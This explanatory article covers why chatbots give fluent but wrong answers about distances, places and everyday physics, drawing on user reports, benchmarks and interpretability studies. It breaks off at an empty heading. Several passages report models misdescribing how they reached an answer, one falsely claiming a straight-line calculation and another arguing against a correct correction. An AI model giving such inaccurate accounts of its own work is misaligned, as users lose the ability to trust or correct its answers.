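# Confidently wrong factual answers from chatbots: distances, physics and why the errors persist

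## How a chatbot comes to answer a factual question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written questions in ordinary language. They compose their answers with a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the program on text. A chatbot may misstate the distance between two cities, put a town in the wrong country or explain a physical effect backwards, and its answer will be as fluent as a correct one.

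The question "How far is it from Tokyo to Sydney?", which has a definite answer, can show how a chatbot arrives at an answer. The great-circle distance, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, is about 7,826 km (4,863 miles). Recorded flights between Sydney and Tokyo's Haneda airport in August and September 2025 were a little longer, at roughly 7,880 to 8,150 km.

### From the question to a sentence

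The model receives the question as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and this process, called next-token prediction, repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample a user sees. The software may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random, favouring more likely tokens, in which case the same question can produce different answers.

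Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has written "about 7," and gives the continuation "800" a probability of 85%, "900" 7% and "300" 5%. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, roughly one answer in twenty would put the distance at 7,300 km. That answer would have the same grammar, unit and tone as the correct one, because the same calculation produces both and includes no step that checks the number against a map.

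The spread in a model's answers becomes obvious when it lacks the fact altogether. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) lists the usual sources of such data: the public internet, material from partner organisations, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide. None of this text is labelled "true" or "false". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses that point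 to explain why large models rarely misspell words but do invent birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but a particular person's birthday can't be predicted from patterns in other text. The distance between two cities can be calculated from their coordinates, but a model that answers at once has to produce the figure much as it would produce a birthday.

After pretraining, a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of instructions with good responses, then have it produce its own responses and reward those that human raters prefer or an automatic rater scores highly. Lin stresses that these steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so a chatbot's polite, assured manner is not separate from a neutral store of facts. Post-training can also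 teach a model to say that it does not know, although Kalai and colleagues argue that current training and testing favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

### What the weights hold

Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Lin describes it as a lossy, biased compression of the training data, and distinguishes it from the text the model is currently processing (the conversation and any documents the product has added) and from files and user profiles that the product stores outside the model. Training on many passages about Tokyo and Sydney adjusts the weights, but it doesn't store the distance between the two cities in a table.

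How well a model retains a fact through this compression depends on the model's size and on how much the training text covers the topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured recall of scholarly references in 16 models and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results using only those two quantities. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation. At the low end, models fill in a template with fabricated details. Recall then climbs steadily before levelling off at the top. The study did not test distances, but if they follow the same pattern, models should be more accurate about the distance between two much-discussed capitals or large cities than between two villages.

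A model can also store a fact in its weights and fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing piece. To find out whether the model could use the fact, they asked four plain questions about it, two in the article's direction (such as where Oasis played their first show) and two reversed (such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club). A fact counted as known only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

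By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning the strongest models failed to recall 26–34% of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A wrong answer about a well-documented matter is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it. The results do not show that models have stored more obscure facts, such as the distance between any two villages, because Wikipedia is a collection of fairly prominent facts.

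### Three routes to an answer

The most direct way for a model to answer is from parametric memory. It reads the question and immediately begins its reply with "about 7,800 km". This is also the most common kind of use, at least in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the safety tests in its August 2026 update at the lowest reasoning settings to capture "the vast majority of usage".

On the second route the model writes out working before it answers. Developers train it to do so by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as a process through which models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. For the distance question, the working might start from the latitudes and longitudes of the two cities (35.68° N, 139.69° E for Tokyo; 33.87° S, 151.21° E for Sydney) and apply the formula for the angle θ between two points on a sphere:

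cos θ = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, with southern ones negative, and Δλ is the difference in longitude, 11.52°. The right-hand side comes to −0.325 + 0.661 = 0.336, which gives an angle of 70.38°. One degree along the surface is about 111.2 km, so the distance is 7,826 km. If a model drops the minus sign on Sydney's latitude, it gets 0.986, an angle of 9.6° and a distance of about 1,070 km, but every line of its working would still look competent.

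Working of this kind helps with more than arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. Reasoning also helps models recall stored facts that they miss when answering directly. In the Wikipedia test, it cut the share of facts that the strongest models failed to recall to 11–12%. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) traced such gains to two mechanisms. The extra tokens give the model room for more computation, and writing down related facts helps it recall the right one. The paper also found that the final answer is more often wrong when the working contains an invented intermediate fact.

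The working a chatbot writes out does not always describe what happened inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by present standards. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When a question required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes reported a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the missing trace suggests, but does not prove, that the calculation never happened. The finding is still relevant to questions about distance, because the distance formula uses cosines.

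The third route is to get information from outside the model. The model may issue a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a calculator or a routing engine, or the product may run a web search and add the results to the text that the model reads. The answer can then have grounding, meaning that it rests on retrieved documents or tool results instead of parametric memory. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that the chatbot may search without being asked when a question would benefit from current information, and that it typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries. The page also warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

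A chatbot can base its answer on a web page and still be wrong. According to a page on the flight-information site aerobase.app, for example, Sydney is 24,493 km from Tokyo and there are no direct flights between them. But no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart by the shortest route, and Qantas and All Nippon Airways both flew between the two cities nonstop in September 2025. The page's figure is presumably the length of an itinerary through the United States, since it lists Houston, Dallas and Los Angeles as the usual stops.

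A reader often cannot tell which route a reply took. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the fast setting for that later model could switch to reasoning by itself without always showing it. The choice has since become more visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that lets paying users set the reasoning effort, though a setting for business customers still allows automatic extra reasoning in fast mode. Citations are a useful sign of a search, but OpenAI says only that a searched answer "may include" them. Lin cites user research in which people confused model-generated text with text found by a search.

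### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The model produces it by the same process as its other answers, so the word is misleading in suggesting a disorder of perception. A model can instead abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstaining on the distance between Tokyo and Sydney would be unhelpful, but it would not give the user a false number.

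Anthropic's inspection of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model either answers a question or declines. The researchers found a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features that suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit active. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. Tokyo and Sydney are very familiar names, so if the mechanism works for places as it does for people, the model could answer whether or not it can recall the distance between them.

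Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a chatbot answers 50 distance questions and says it is 80% sure of each answer, it is well calibrated at that level if 40 are right and overconfident if only 25 are. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly always wrong, for example if it states 10% confidence and is right one time in ten. Fluent wording is not a measure of confidence, and getting a meaningful confidence percentage from a model is a research problem.

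When the answer about Tokyo and Sydney is wrong, the error can have any of four sources:

- The model never learned the distance, or cannot recall it, and produces a plausible number in its place.
- The model learned a falsehood, such as the 24,493 km on the flight site.
- A calculation went wrong, as when the minus sign disappears from Sydney's latitude.
- The model misread the question and gave, say, the distance to Sydney in Nova Scotia.

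A single wrong answer seldom shows where it came from, and some kinds of evidence about chatbots' errors reveal more than others. Users' reports show that a particular person received a particular error, but not how common such errors are. In controlled tests, researchers ask several models the same set of distance or physics questions and measure how often each gets them wrong. In closed-book tests they also switch off search and tools, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training (its parametric memory). Audits of everyday use come closer to the error rate that people encounter, but usually don't show how the chatbot arrived at each answer. Statistical theory can explain why training would lead models to guess. Researchers who study confidence look for a usable sign, inside the model or in its wording, that an answer is unreliable. Trials of remedies measure whether errors become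 rarer when the chatbot can search, use a calculator or decline to answer.

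## Errors that users have reported

Users who catch a chatbot in a factual error often post the exchange online. The most useful posts give the exact question, the reply and a correct answer from an independent source. Few of them also include the model's version and settings, and the cause of the error is harder to trace without these details.

### Distances, places and routes

A thread titled *AI Cannot Be Trusted*, on the forum of the electronics supplier SparkFun, has an unusually complete example. A user named Chris, who harvests lumber for a living, was checking survey pins against the measurements in a property deed. Chris recorded the latitude and longitude of four pins with a high-precision satellite receiver, gave the same coordinates to five chatbots and asked for the distances from each pin to the next. The mapping app SW Maps supplied a comparison. All distances are in feet:

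| Source of the figure | First leg | Second leg | Third leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW Maps | 707.4 | 201.4 | 2,671.7 |
| Property deed | 708.2 | 201.5 | 2,677.8 |
| Grok | 709 | 201 | 2,675 |
| Google's AI Mode | 706 | 201 | 2,693 |
| ChatGPT | 708.6 | 189.0 | 2,708.6 |
| Claude | 715 | 215 | 2,850 |
| Perplexity | 710 | 200 | 2,420 |

All five chatbots came within about 1% on the first leg. On the third, Claude's figure was 7% too high and Perplexity's was 9% too low. Perplexity named a suitable method, the haversine formula for great-circle distance, but still gave the wrong number. ChatGPT gave the length of the second leg to a tenth of a foot but was off by 12 feet.

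Chris then asked Grok to repeat the calculation with every decimal place, and it returned 708.90, 201.27 and 2,674.73 feet. The haversine formula gives the same values for a spherical Earth with a radius of 6,371 km. They differ from the SW Maps figures by up to three feet, mostly because the formula ignores the Earth's slight flattening. Grok evidently did the calculation or passed it to a program that did, although another forum member took the comparison as proof that language models are bad at maths. Chris did not record which chatbots had a calculator available.

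Some distance questions are harder because the chatbot must first find the right places. In *Truth, Trust, AI, Tech, Universities, and Policy*, apparently written in 2026, Tom Forth asked whether London or Paris is closer to its country's population centre, the average position of all the country's residents. Forth, who runs a technology company, worked out the answer by hand before asking any chatbot. London is 169 km from the British centre, a field between Burton upon Trent and Tamworth, and Paris is 199 km from the French one.

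Forth compared this with seven AI answers. Two were posted by people replying to the question online, and the other five came from Mistral, Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, three of them on paid plans at their highest settings. Forth disqualified Grok, which had picked the right city only by reading the two AI replies already posted. Of the remaining six answers, three were right and three wrong. That is too few to estimate an error rate, and a random guess between two cities would also be right half the time. The errors in the working are more informative. Most models wrote that they had included Northern Ireland but used the population centre of England or of Great Britain, for which figures are easier to find online. Others used decades-old centres for France, or driving distances instead of straight-line distances.

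Forth's challenges made some answers worse. One model had used the driving distance to London but replied that it had calculated a straight line. When Forth pressed the point, it named a village at that straight-line distance from London as the population centre of the UK. Another got the arithmetic wrong and disputed Forth's correction at length before accepting it. Forth calls this lying, but it may be less deliberate. Claude 3.5 Haiku also misdescribed how it had added two numbers when Anthropic's researchers asked.

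A chatbot can also reverse its answer without being challenged. In *AI will move mountains*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer describes looking for lodging within walking distance of a conference in Bergamo, an Italian city with a medieval upper town on a hill and a modern lower town in the valley. Meyer asked ChatGPT which part the venue was in, and it said the lower town. The venue, a former convent, is in the upper town. Meyer then noticed that the Italian words for "upper town" were in the wrong order in the question, corrected only that, and asked again. ChatGPT apologised, although Meyer had not complained, and gave the opposite answer. The exchange probably dates from August 2023, when ChatGPT's training data ran only to September 2021. ChatGPT gave both answers in the same assured tone, and Meyer had to look elsewhere to find out which was right.

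In the spring of 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford told a story about a runner on the way to the London Marathon. According to a summary by the website AI Directory, ChatGPT told the runner to reach the start by taking a train from Liverpool Street to Blackheath, but no such train exists. When challenged, it offered a correction that relied on the Elizabeth line running straight to London Bridge, which it does not. In *Why you have to be so careful accepting answers from AI*, exchemist (2026), a reader of the column, remembers the destination as Greenwich, which also has no train from Liverpool Street. The reader adds that the runner believed the route because ChatGPT had supplied a friendly rationale, including a warning that the Circle line would be busy. Google Maps would have given a correct route.

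### National statistics and everyday physics

In September 2025, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, the news site Futurism reported a Reddit user's complaint that the model had given wrong figures for the gross domestic product (GDP) of various countries. Some were double the true values. GPT-5 put Poland's GDP at more than $2 trillion, while the International Monetary Fund put it at about $979 billion. Futurism guessed that the model had picked up a boast by Poland's president that the economy had passed $1 trillion, but that is only about half the figure GPT-5 gave. More likely, GPT-5 mislabeled a real statistic, Poland's GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower local prices and is roughly $2 trillion.

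The user estimated that GPT-5 was wrong on basic facts more than half the time, but had checked only the numbers that looked suspicious. A GDP figure that was 7% too high, as Claude's figure for the third leg was in the survey comparison, would probably have gone unnoticed. Users' reports therefore over-represent errors large enough to look odd and miss the moderate ones that readers are more likely to act on.

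Some wrong answers contradict themselves. In 2024 a member of Physics Forums, in the thread *ChatGPT Examples, Good and Bad*, quoted Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, on the dust limits for the least strict class of cleanroom. The summary first gave a limit of 352,000,000 particles per cubic metre for particles of at least 0.5 micrometres. Its next sentence gave 35,200,000, the figure in the international standard. Even a reader who didn't know the standard could see that one of the two had to be wrong.

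IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes a puzzle about everyday physics that Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos about chatbots, gave to several of them. He said that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup is upside down, so the answer is to turn it over. The chatbots replied that nobody could drink from it, and ChatGPT suggested that it was a novelty gift. ChatGPT still called the cup unusable after Nguyen showed it a photo. When he turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT concluded that it "must be one of those reversible cups."

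Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says the errors persist because a model does not learn from corrections in real time; its weights change only when the developer trains it again. This explains why the next user gets the same wrong answer. It does not fully explain Nguyen's exchange, because ChatGPT's input for its next reply included the photo and the earlier messages, and it interpreted that evidence to fit its first answer.

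### The missing conversation and the missing count

News reports of harm often don't include the conversation with the chatbot. At the end of August 2026, rangers rescued three novice hikers from a canyon on Mount Shasta in California. They had left their camp at 3 a.m., planning an eight-hour ascent, and reached the summit around 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time to turn back. The hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for the route and packing list. In *PSA*, Engadget's Mariella Moon (2026) wrote that Gemini had "reportedly" told them the climb would take eight hours. But the sheriff's statement, as quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), says that Gemini recommended too little food and water and does not attribute the eight-hour plan to it.

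Without the conversation, nobody can tell whether Gemini gave a wrong time, gave a reasonable time for fitter climbers, or answered a question that left out the group's inexperience. In *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, Christine Peterson (2026) notes that the hikers had also overestimated their fitness and kept climbing in the late afternoon. Peterson also describes a 16-year-old whom a helicopter crew rescued from a ledge in British Columbia. News stories focused on the teenager's use of Claude, but the hiker later reported also planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. Peterson's clearest example of a factual error is an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Rangers met a man carrying it at a trailhead, and this smaller error led to no rescue.

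Such stories also leave out the people who received good advice. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, according to the park's superintendent. If chatbots were sending a large fraction of those people into danger, rescues might rise, but Peterson found no such increase. The Mount Shasta rangers were having an average year, and Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At that pace, the state would end the year near its 2024 level. Rescue totals are only a rough measure, however, because they also depend on weather and visitor numbers, and most wrong answers about a trail cause nothing worse than a detour.

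Researchers have tried to collect user reports more systematically. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) surveyed 63 students about the hallucinations they had encountered. Fifty-eight gave usable answers, which the researchers divided into 152 comments and coded by theme. Of the comments, 91% described a type of hallucination or a subject in which it occurred, and only 4% attributed the problem to the student's own prompt, for example because it was too vague. A few students thought that newer models hallucinate less.

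*What Users Value and Critique* (2025) analysed app-store reviews of AI-powered mobile apps and grouped the comments into 18 positive and 15 negative topics. More than 41,000 reviews contained both praise and criticism, so a user who complains about an app may still find it useful.

Both studies avoid the bias of a single viral post, but they count comments rather than answers. A student may remember one invented reference and forget a hundred correct ones, and students and reviewers can't report false answers that they believed. OpenAI can examine the answers more directly because it holds the conversations, and it has measured errors in those that users flagged.

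### The car wash question

In February 2026 people began posting chatbots' answers to a question that later became a test with a proper count of the results: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is only 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but many chatbots recommended walking. This is a stock-answer error, in which a model gives the familiar answer to a similar, well-known question (here, whether to drive a very short distance) instead of answering the question asked. Physics problems can trigger the same kind of error.

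Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model through Opper, which sells access to many models through one interface. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five chose "drive" every time, 15 did so some of the time and 33 never did. The five were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The first answer was a poor guide to the later ones for Perplexity's Sonar, which was right at first and then wrong all ten times, and for GLM-4.7, which was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

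Even ten runs leave considerable uncertainty, because a model that is right 80% of the time will still get all ten right about one time in nine. The scores also count correct answers given for bad reasons. Sonar Pro sometimes chose to drive on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. A polling company put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but the result is evidence against the idea that everyone gets the question right. Opper has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells tools for giving models better context and recommends them at the end of the article.

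IBM's Chris Hay attributed the failures mainly to small models and to models with reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results only loosely fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right in two of ten runs and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, with the car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question, by average odds that ranged from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Hiding the distance moved every model towards "drive", but changing the user's goal had small and inconsistent effects. The study also varied the distance, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same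 way for both, even though only the car wash trip required a car.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" in every phrasing, yet in Wunderlich's test it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs. The two tests used different wording, distances and answer formats, and other experiments show how much such details can matter. Heejin Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no added instructions, it was never right. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt, of the kind commercial products use, the model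 was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. Chatbot products add instructions that the user doesn't see, so the same model can fail in an app and pass in a laboratory test, or the reverse.

Danilevsky says that models no longer fail the car wash and cup questions because both have circulated on Reddit and the models have since learned them. New questions of the same type are a better test of whether models have improved. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 of them with the help of language models. Each question hides an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, in what looks like a calculation problem. A model passed only if it pointed out the impossibility and did not then give a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, at 54.8%,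 followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's repeats, scored 44.5%.

These scores exaggerate how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that had already defeated a strong reasoning model. All 12 models also predate GPT-6. Many of the failures did not come from ignorance. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 often noted that the task was impossible and then helped with it anyway. When the researchers revisited some of the failed questions and asked only about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it.

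## Tests of distance and location questions

To work out how far apart two places are, a chatbot has to identify the places the user means, recall where they are and apply a formula. For a travel distance, it also needs information about the roads or railway lines. A model can skip these steps if it has memorised the distance. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately and found that recent models are good at the calculation but much worse at recalling exactly where places are.

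### Calculating the distance

A common method is the haversine formula, which Perplexity named in the survey-pin comparison before giving a wrong number. It gives the great-circle distance d between two points as

d = 2R arcsin √[sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)]

Here R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The cosine formula in the Tokyo–Sydney example gives the same result over long distances but is prone to rounding errors over short ones, because the cosine of a tiny angle is almost 1.

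The haversine formula gives the distance between Portland, Oregon (45.5202° N, 122.6742° W) and Toronto (43.6532° N, 79.3832° W). Their latitudes differ by 1.8670°, and the squared sine of half that angle is 0.000265. Their longitudes differ by 43.2910°, and the squared sine of half that angle is 0.13606. Multiplying this second value by the cosines of the two latitudes, 0.70066 and 0.72353, gives 0.068975. Adding the latitude term, 0.000265, gives 0.06924. The square root of that sum is 0.26314, whose arcsine is 0.26627 radians. Multiplying by twice the Earth's radius gives 3,393 km.

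Suppose a model uses a longitude for Toronto that is 0.2° too far east, an error of about 16 km. The distance comes out at 3,408 km, less than half a percent too long, and few users would mind. The same error matters much more over short distances. If it affects one end of a 5 km trip, the result can be anything from 11 to 21 km, depending on the direction.

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on this calculation and 16 other tasks, using more than 18,000 cities and towns from the GeoNames database. The models had no tools and were allowed, but not asked, to show their working. The researchers kept reasoning effort low for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and switched reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the models from Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral. All 14 models are older than GPT-6.

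In the distance task, the prompt gave the coordinates of both places, such as Djenné in Mali and Parbhani in India, which are 8,610.5 km apart. Each model's score was 100% minus its average percentage error. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 99.9%, so their answers were off by 0.1% on average. The average score across all the models was 90.6%, and the weakest, Qwen3-8B, scored 68.2%.

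Every pair in this task was at least 50 km apart, whereas neighbouring survey pins were less than a kilometre apart, where the answer depends on the last few decimal places of the coordinates. The near-perfect scores therefore don't contradict the errors of several percent that some chatbots made on the pins.

Longer calculations were also harder. No model scored above 54% on calculating the area of a polygon, and nine of the 14 scored zero. In one case GPT-4.1 correctly proposed the spherical excess formula for a four-sided area in eastern Australia, wrote that an "approximate calculation" gave 2,200,000 km², and stopped there. The true area is 371,518 km².

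### Recalling where places are

In another task, Truong and colleagues gave each model a pair of coordinates and asked which city was there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right city 23% of the time, and the average was 7.3%. The models did much better with larger areas, getting the province or state right in 26–73% of cases and the country in 59–97%, depending on the model.

When a model got the city wrong, it tended to name a larger one in the area. GPT-4.1 mistook the Colombian town of Villanueva for Maicao, in the same province. Truong and colleagues describe Maicao as 50 km away, but the haversine formula gives nearly 120 km.

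The task is harsh because GeoNames gives each city a single point on the map, and naming a neighbouring city scores zero even if the given coordinates lie close to the boundary. For example, one correct answer was Canidelo, a suburb across the river from Porto in Portugal. A model that answered "Porto", whose centre is less than 5 km away, would presumably have scored zero.

Distance questions also work in the opposite direction, from a place's name to its coordinates. In a test closer to this, the researchers gave models a place's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. The models came within 0.1° (11 km at the equator and less towards the poles) only 8.3% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 12.4% of the time. One question asked about a San Diego at 10.33° N, far south of the Californian city at nearly 33° N. The test is therefore much more informative about small towns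 than about capitals.

The researchers also added random errors of up to about a kilometre to the coordinates in the city-naming task, and accuracy hardly changed. They take this as a sign of "genuine coordinate understanding rather than memorization". The result rules out a model that only matches exact strings of digits. But a point a kilometre from a town is usually still nearest to that town, so a model that had memorised rounded coordinates would also pass.

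Accuracy in naming cities also varied by region, averaging 14.7% in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe but 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. When the prompt supplied the coordinates and the models only had to calculate a distance, the regions differed by less than nine percentage points. Truong and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from uneven training text and not from the arithmetic.

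Western places did not have this advantage on every task. When the researchers asked for the compass direction between two named cities on the same continent, without giving coordinates, the average score was 51.8%. North America scored 48.1%, the lowest of the ten regions except East Asia. Eastern Europe scored highest, at 59.7%.

An earlier test, described in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), found a similar preference for one Western city. It used multiple-choice questions about places and roads in Beijing, London and New York. All seven models in the city comparison did best on New York, but the top score there was only 51%, and random guessing gave 34%. The test did not separate strong models from weak ones very well. On the Beijing questions, a model with half a billion weights scored 42.9% and GPT-4o scored 43.7%.

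Calculation and recall appear to be separate abilities. When Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on their own questions, its average score rose by 4.3 percentage points on the coordinate tasks but fell by 1.6 points on the tasks that need geographic knowledge.

### The map inside the model

Studies of models' internal workings help explain why a model may identify a town's country but not its position. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world into Meta's Llama-2 models. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a name, and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from them. They then tested the formula on places left out of the fitting.

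With the largest Llama-2 model, the formula accounted for 91% of the variation in the places' positions worldwide (an R² of 0.91), 86% for places in the United States and 36% for places within New York City. Even at an R² of 0.91, the remaining errors are about 30% as large as the spread of the places themselves, since √0.09 is 0.3. On a world map that is at least several hundred kilometres. Such a map could show that two neighbouring towns are both in Austria, but not how far apart they are.

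The formula could also succeed without any map in the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the fitting process could supply each country's location, and the formula would put every place near the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the fitting. The formula then did clearly worse but still much better than chance, placing the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot. They call this weak evidence for a real internal map.

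Barenholtz (2026) challenges that reading in *World Properties without World Models*. He repeated the analysis without a language model, using static word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear with. The averaged lists for the words in each place's name accounted for 50–59% of the variation. Llama-2 did considerably better, mostly because it was better at putting places in the right country. Every method ordered places within a country poorly.

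According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the spelling of place names can account for half to two-thirds of the raw score for the world and the United States. Llama-2's activations still captured 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained, so the model had learned more than how place names are spelled in different parts of the world.

None of this proves that a model uses the information when it answers. The best evidence that it does is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). When they altered a model's activations to move a city away from its correct position on the internal map, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the city closer to its correct position helped only a little. The experiment didn't test distances, so it doesn't show whether a model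 uses its internal map to estimate them.

### Judging cities by their countries

People often judge where a city is by the region that contains it. In a 1978 experiment by Stevens and Coupe, people in San Diego drew the direction to Reno, Nevada, from memory. Most drew it to the northeast, but Reno is northwest of San Diego. They seem to have reasoned that Nevada is east of California, so a city in Nevada must be east of a city in California. Psychologists call this hierarchical bias.

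Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, looked for the same bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. They asked each model 14 questions, ten times each, about the direction from one city to another. In seven of the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggested the wrong answer. GPT-4 got 33% of these right, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama-2 7%. All three scored above 85% on the other seven.

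One of the misleading questions was about the direction from Portland to Toronto. Toronto is almost two degrees of latitude further south than Portland, although Canada is mostly north of the United States. The expected answer was "southeast", but none of the models gave it in any of its ten attempts. The most common answer was "northeast". GPT-4 got the direction wrong even though it could write out the correct coordinates of both cities.

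The models' answers here are more defensible than the paper suggests. The shortest route from Portland to Toronto curves northwards, so a plane following it would leave Portland on a bearing of about 78°, slightly north of due east. For two other questions, about the directions from Rome to Philadelphia and from Monaco to Chicago, the expected answer was "southwest", but the shortest route starts out to the northwest, as the models usually said. Without these three questions, GPT-4 was right in 23 of 40 attempts, GPT-3.5 in 11 and Llama-2 in five. These results are still far below 85%, so the bias remains, but for GPT-4 it is much smaller than the published figure suggests.

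Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, an extended set of 22 such questions, and it got nine right. When they added each city's coordinates to the question, it got 14 right. These were all the questions that tested for errors caused by misleading regions or by treating Europe and North America as being at the same latitude. It got the other eight, which tested for different distortions, wrong both times. On a separate set of 66 questions about maps and trips, adding coordinates raised the score from 50 to 54. These are small samples from a single model, but they agree with the earlier results. GPT-4.1 could often compare positions but went wrong because it did not recall or use them.

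### Questions about streets and buildings

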